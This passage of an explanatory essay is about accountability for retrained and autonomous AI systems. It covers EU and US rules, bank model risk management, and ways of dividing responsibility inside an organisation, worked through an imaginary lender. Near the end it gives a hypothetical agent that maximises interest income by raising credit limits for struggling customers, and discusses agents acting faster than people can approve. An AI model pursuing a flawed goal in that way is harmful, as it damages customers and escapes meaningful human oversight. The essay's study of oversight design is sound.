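The new provider may know much less about the model than the original vendor. The 2026 amendments therefore specify the help the vendor must give, which includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A vendor that fails to cooperate can now face a fine. The vendor does not owe this help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

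These rules give the lender a reason to decide in advance who may retrain the model. Otherwise, a routine update by its own engineers could make the lender the provider, and its managers might not find out until something had gone wrong.

### Approving changes before they happen

US medical device law treats retraining similarly, but requires a regulator's approval in advance. A maker normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

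The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts. The examples below are for an imaginary system that reads mammograms.

| Part of the plan | What the maker specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it intends to make | Retraining the system to read images from two more types of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version | Testing on images kept out of training, with a minimum detection rate |
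| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how it will control the risks | Checking that better results on new scanners do not worsen results on old ones |

The plan must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the maker cannot release it under the plan. For any other change, such as using the system to diagnose a different disease, the maker has to go back to the FDA. The guidance covers automatic updates and those that staff carry out, and allows updates to differ between hospitals.

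This is a better arrangement for accountability than monthly retraining without a plan, because a reviewer can compare each version with what the maker promised. But it can still miss problems in how people use the model. A new version could pass every accuracy test and still make mistakes where radiologists don't expect them, as happened to the lender's officers with seasonal businesses. The protocol should explain how the maker will tell users about an update, and that notice needs to cover where new mistakes are likely.

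### Software that goes on learning after sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products that reached the market before then remain under the 1985 directive.

The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can be death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of property or data that the victim did not use only for work. The directive could help a patient whose cancer an AI system missed, but not a bakery wrongly refused a loan, because purely financial losses do not count.

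A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias concluded nearly the opposite about the manufacturer of his self-adjusting elevator. The executive in his example lost only money, however, and so would still have no claim under the directive.

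Makers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose that defence if the defect came from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. A hospital that substantially modifies a system outside the maker's control and puts it into service can become liable as a manufacturer.

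Planning a change in advance can spare a provider a new conformity assessment under the AI Act, but it does not protect the maker from liability under European product liability law if the planned update makes the product defective.

The directive also makes poor record-keeping risky. A court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise, which may be difficult if it has overwritten the version involved.

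In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone with a purely financial loss must therefore rely mainly on national liability law, or on other rules such as those against discrimination.

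### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies that required governments to keep people involved in algorithmic decisions. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that staff keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input.

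Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge an algorithm's advice, and their overrides often make decisions worse. The second is that the policies then legitimise flawed algorithms. With the law's approval, an agency can answer criticism of a poor system by pointing to the employee who oversees it, and can use that employee as a moral crumple zone who takes the blame when the system fails.

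The evidence from workplaces supports much of the first objection. It holds for most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, but the Allegheny County call workers, who could look up the original records, are a partial exception.

One reply to the second objection is that a law can set conditions for oversight as well as require it. The AI Act, which the EU adopted two years after Green's article, requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. If an organisation blames an overseer who had none of these, it comes close to admitting that it broke the law. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an oversight role that somebody genuinely carries out from one that exists only on paper.

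Baum and colleagues also argue that because AI agents may take dozens of small actions an hour, a person has to do much of the oversight beforehand, by setting rules, limits and conditions under which the agent must ask a human. That person should then have to answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. At the lender, this reasoning would hold the manager who chose the cut-off and the time limit accountable ahead of the officer.

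The AI Act is weaker on testing oversight. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review the case. The Act requires providers to test their systems, but Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require a deployer to measure whether its overseers catch errors. A lender could train its officers, give them authority and keep every log, and still not know whether the officers make its decisions better or worse.

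## Ways to assign responsibility inside the organisation

The law usually holds the lender answerable to outsiders but lets the lender decide who is responsible internally. Most accountability gaps arise because nobody can find the cause of a failure, the person held responsible lacked authority, or nobody had a reason to take care. An internal arrangement has to address all three problems, but each of the common arrangements addresses only some of them.

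| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | What it can leave open | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named owner for the whole decision process | Each department blames another | The owner may lack the power to change anything | Argument |
| Separate owners for model changes and case decisions | Officers answer for the model team's choices | Nobody owns the joint result | Argument |
| Independent validation of the model | The model team judges its own work | How staff will use the model | Long use in banks |
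| Override rights with recorded reasons | Officers cannot act on what they know | Some overrides make decisions worse | Experiments on overrides, argument for recording reasons |
| Joint review of incidents | The cause lies between departments | Everyone contributed, so nobody answers | Argument |

Override rights have the most direct evidence, but it is mixed, as the two spare-parts experiments show. Recording reasons could make officers reluctant to take good advice, as being watched did with Almog's freelancers. Banks have long used validation, which shows that it is workable, but their experience doesn't show how many bad decisions it prevents.

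### How banks divide the work

Banks have the most developed system of separate owners. They call it model risk management, where model risk means the possible losses from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. The main US text was a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued the same guidance. The regulators also withdrew several related documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

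The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes sound practice but sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The imaginary lender is far smaller, but it could copy the division of labour.

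Developers choose the data, assumptions and method, and test whether the model performs as intended. Users, such as loan officers and their managers, know the business and can question results that surprise them. Validators assess the model's reliability and limits, normally before anyone uses it. If internal auditors are involved, they check that the others are doing these jobs properly, without repeating the validation.

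Validators are supposed to provide "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A consultant who has never worked on credit models may miss a fault. An engineer on the model team may notice it but stand to lose a bonus if the release is late. A junior analyst may report it, but the lender may release the model anyway. A separate validation department does not solve these problems by itself. The regulators write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, whatever the organisational structure.

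The guidance tells banks to be clear about which individuals are responsible for development, validation and monitoring, but it does not say who should approve a retraining. How often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra precautions, such as limiting the model's use. Each bank therefore has to decide which retrainings are routine.

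If a full validation takes three weeks, the lender's validators could hardly repeat it for every monthly version. They could instead validate the retraining procedure once a year and set limits for the versions it produces, much as a medical device maker does in a change control plan. The model team might release a version on its own authority if it changes the recommendation on fewer than 3% of recent files and is not noticeably less accurate for any type of business. Any other version would go to the validators first.

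Validators who look only at the model can approve a harmful change. The version that moved the model's errors to seasonal businesses would probably have passed their review, because the model had become more accurate. The guidance mentions that developers may test a model together with its users. Such a test might have shown that the officers were still checking the wrong files. A safer rule would require validators to ask, before each release, where the errors have moved and who will tell the officers.

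A bank that buys a model from a vendor still has to validate it, or pay someone else to. The vendor may keep its code and data secret, so the bank may have to rely more on comparing the model's results with actual outcomes. If the vendor adapts the model to the bank's needs, the bank should document and justify the changes.

### Matching accountability to control

After separating developers from users, an organisation still has to decide which of them should answer for a bad loan. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue in *Taming Artificial Intelligence* (*Academy of Management Review*) that people should be accountable only for what they control. People have control, in their sense, when they understand what the system is doing, can predict what it will do next and can influence the result. Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability motivates them to do it. Risk grows when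 someone has only one of the two, especially when a person with control passes accountability to someone without control.

They divide AI systems by how far each one adapts by itself.

| AI system | Who controls the results | Who answers for the results |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a programmed system or a model with few parameters | Users, if they understand it and make the final decision | Users |
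| Complex, but frozen after training | Users partly at best, and developers partly, by limiting how people use it | Developers |
| Complex, and still learning from new data | Developers partly, through testing and monitoring | Developers, or their senior managers if the developers cannot control it |

Each answer holds only if the organisation has provided the conditions for control. Users need, for example, time to add their own judgement and freedom to override the system without being punished. A loan officer with a simple scorecard but only four minutes per file would therefore not be fully accountable, even though her system is in the first row. If the lender instead used a complex model that stayed fixed between retrainings, the second row would apply, and the model team would answer for more of the results.

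Grote and colleagues recommend that developers, users and their managers negotiate this division before they build the system and again as it changes. They should share what they know, try to see the problem from each other's position and treat accountability as a common duty. They can also choose a simpler system so that its users can control it. In one example, researchers and a public health agency developing a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool consulted at length, then chose a model that everyone involved could understand over a slightly more accurate but much more complex one.

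This theory has six propositions, which Grote and colleagues leave to future research to test. Their cases illustrate the argument but don't compare organisations that matched control to accountability with organisations that did not. Some older research they cite is consistent with the theory. One study found that accountability causes employees less stress when they have more control over their own work. A 1999 review found that feeling accountable reduces people's biases only if they understand those biases. If that holds in lending, telling officers that they will answer for deferring too much will help little unless they also learn how automation bias works.

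The weakest part of the theory is the negotiation. Grote and colleagues accept that powerful parties often get better terms at the expense of weaker ones, but hope that a shared norm of accountability and the benefits of cooperation will lead the powerful to make concessions. But a manager who can leave a loan officer to answer for defaults already benefits from the arrangement, and may not want to negotiate. Making everyone jointly accountable for every decision could also bring back the problem of many hands, so the lender would still need to write down who does what.

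### One name or the whole system

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group published an article on who should answer for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe wrote it after consulting a panel of experts. According to SmarterArticles, 29 experts responded to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail," with 72% agreeing and 17% disagreeing. One panellist, Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, thought treating agents this way might be fine when the stakes are low.

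The article recommends naming an accountable person for each decision, because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. It also recommends governing "the system, not the agent", so that responsibility extends to the developers, the company that uses the agent and the people who decided what it should do. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because naming one person is much easier than holding a whole chain of people to account, and a court or newspaper will look for the named person first.

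The panel did not vote on that question, and the same article gives both recommendations, so the 72% figure does not support one over the other. An organisation can follow both if the named owner answers first and can require answers from everyone else. For example, the owner might require the model team to explain the score and the manager to explain the time limit, then tell the board why the bakery's loan failed.

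A named owner is most useful when each department does its own job well but nobody watches the combined result. At the lender, both the model team and the training department could miss that a new version of the model makes the final decisions worse. An owner could notice this and act, provided she can see the records, suspend a version, change the time allowed per file and move money between the two budgets.

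A named owner who can do none of this only takes the blame. The owner is likely to lack these powers when a company chooses the employee closest to the decision, whose signature is already on the file. The company can check by asking what the owner could have stopped last month without anyone's permission.

Naming the wrong person can also make decisions worse. SmarterArticles describes a field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić of banking, recruitment and biotechnology. The study found that companies expected workers to defend AI decisions the workers had not made. When workers could not keep learning from the people they explained the decisions to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI system's answer. For example, a bank officer who has to defend every refusal to customers may start to believe her own explanations.

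### Reviewing a failure together

A joint review brings together everyone who contributed to a bad result. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* calls one version of this "narrative responsibility". The organisation reconstructs how the failure happened instead of looking for a single culprit, shares ownership of the problem among teams, and makes such reflection part of everyday work.

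The article, reprinted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US accident investigators found that the immediate cause was the safety driver's distraction by her phone. They also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about people's tendency to stop monitoring automated systems. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

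The investigators' report is a good model for a joint review because it kept these contributions separate. A vaguer review could conclude that "the system failed" and leave everyone's job unchanged. A finding that "the agent acted autonomously" is no better because, according to an AIhub article on the language of autonomy, it doesn't identify who is responsible. Each finding should name a choice, the person who made it and what that person could have known at the time.

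People may hide mistakes in a review that also decides their bonuses. The lender could establish the facts first and decide on consequences later, but it cannot promise that there will never be any, because under Bovens's definition a review that could never lead to consequences would provide explanation without full accountability.

### Who signs, who stops and who answers

The imaginary lender could combine these arrangements. It could make its chief operating officer the owner of the whole lending process, because she controls both the training and model budgets. It could also hire a part-time validator who reports to her and whose pay does not depend on release dates.

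| Duty | Who has it | Power that must come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a routine retraining | Head of the model team | To delay the release |
| Sign a retraining outside the agreed limits | Chief operating officer, after the validator reports | To refuse it |
| Stop a version | The validator or the head of credit, each acting alone | To restore the previous version the same day |
| Decide on an application | Loan officer | To override the model, take extra time or refer the file to a senior colleague |
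| Answer to a wrongly rejected applicant | Head of credit | To reopen the application |
| Choose between training officers and changing the model | Chief operating officer | To spend from both budgets and pay for a factorial trial |

No experiment has tested this division of responsibility. It is based on the failures it is meant to prevent, and some of its details matter more than they may seem to.

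When a retraining needs both the validator's report and a signature, each person may rely on the other to find the problems, which is the moral hazard Holmström described in teams. The lender can reduce this risk by having each person vouch for something different. The head of the model team would confirm what changed and which tests the version passed. The validator would confirm that she had repeated some of those tests and checked where the errors had moved. The chief operating officer would confirm that the officers knew about the change before it took effect.

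The power to stop a version is also weaker in practice than on paper. A validator who stops a sound version will hear complaints from the model team that day, while the defaults from a bad version she approves will appear a year later and may never be traced to her. Her safest course is therefore to approve. Stopping a version usually does the lender little harm, since last month's version can run for another month. The chief operating officer should therefore expect some stops to prove unnecessary, and should review the work of a validator who has never stopped anything.

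A wrongly rejected applicant needs an answer from somebody with the power to change the result. Suppose a lender rejects a beach café's loan application because the lender's model treats the closed winter months as a collapse in sales. The café's owner complains, and the head of credit reopens the file, approves the loan and apologises. The head of credit owes the owner an answer whoever made the mistake, but who must account to her for it depends on what the review finds.

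| What the review finds | Who answers inside the lender |
|---|---|
| The model team never tested the version on seasonal businesses | Head of the model team |
| The validator warned about seasonal businesses, and the lender released the version anyway | Chief operating officer |
| Nobody told the officers about the new errors | Chief operating officer, who had confirmed that they knew |
| The officer knew about the errors but had only four minutes | The manager who set the time limit |
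| The officer knew, had enough time and did not look | Loan officer |

More than one row may apply. The lender will miss most cases like this because few rejected applicants complain. To find more of them, the head of credit could have reviewers recheck a random sample of rejections each month.

The chief operating officer is also accountable for deciding whether to change the staff training, the model, or neither. Unlike the two department heads, she has the authority to test both changes together, so the board can hold her responsible if she doesn't.

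### When agents act faster than anyone can approve

These arrangements assume that somebody has time to review a decision before it takes effect. Thomas Davenport, a management scholar who had long favoured keeping people in the loop, said at a 2026 symposium that he now doubts this is viable with some agents he has seen, because they work so much faster than people (transcript in Shimabukuro, 2026).

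Suppose a credit-card company lets an AI agent adjust customers' credit limits, and it makes 6,000 changes an hour. An employee who spends four minutes on each change can check 15 an hour, so the company would need 400 people to approve them all. If 1% of the changes are wrong, one employee checking a random sample will take nearly seven hours on average to find the first mistake. By then the agent will have made about 40,000 changes, about 400 of them wrong.

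People cannot approve each case at that speed, and anyone who overrides a decision is trying to undo something that has already happened. Most of the other arrangements can still work if people do their part earlier. Validators can test the agent before release. Managers can set what Grote and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call an operating envelope, which restricts a system to conditions it can handle. The card company might let the agent change credit limits only for customers of at least two years' standing, by no more than $500 each and $1 million an hour in total. Software can enforce those bounds at the agent's speed and stop the agent if it reaches them.

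*Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (Duet, 2026) proposes a written profile of what each agent can do and is permitted to do. Such a profile would make accountability easier to trace, because somebody has to grant each permission, but it could go out of date quickly. *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (BCG, 2025) warns that companies often give a successful agent more autonomy or new abilities, and that these upgrades may not trigger a full review. An agent that gains permission to close accounts, for example, needs a new signature even if nobody has retrained its model.

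Limits on an agent's actions will not help if it pursues the wrong goal within them. The World Economic Forum (2026) argues that autonomous agents typically fail by carrying out a flawed objective extremely well. If the card company tells its agent to maximise interest income, the agent may raise credit limits mainly for people who struggle to repay, without breaking any rules. The executive who chose that objective is then more accountable than the employee checking 15 changes an hour.

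So far, only argument supports these proposals for agents. The new US bank guidance offers little help because it excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving banks to work out suitable controls themselves. The company can at least separate changes it can reverse from those it cannot. It can restore a credit limit the next morning, but may be unable to undo the harm to a customer whose card stopped working at a hospital. For actions like that, it could make the agent wait for a person's approval, though this would slow the work.
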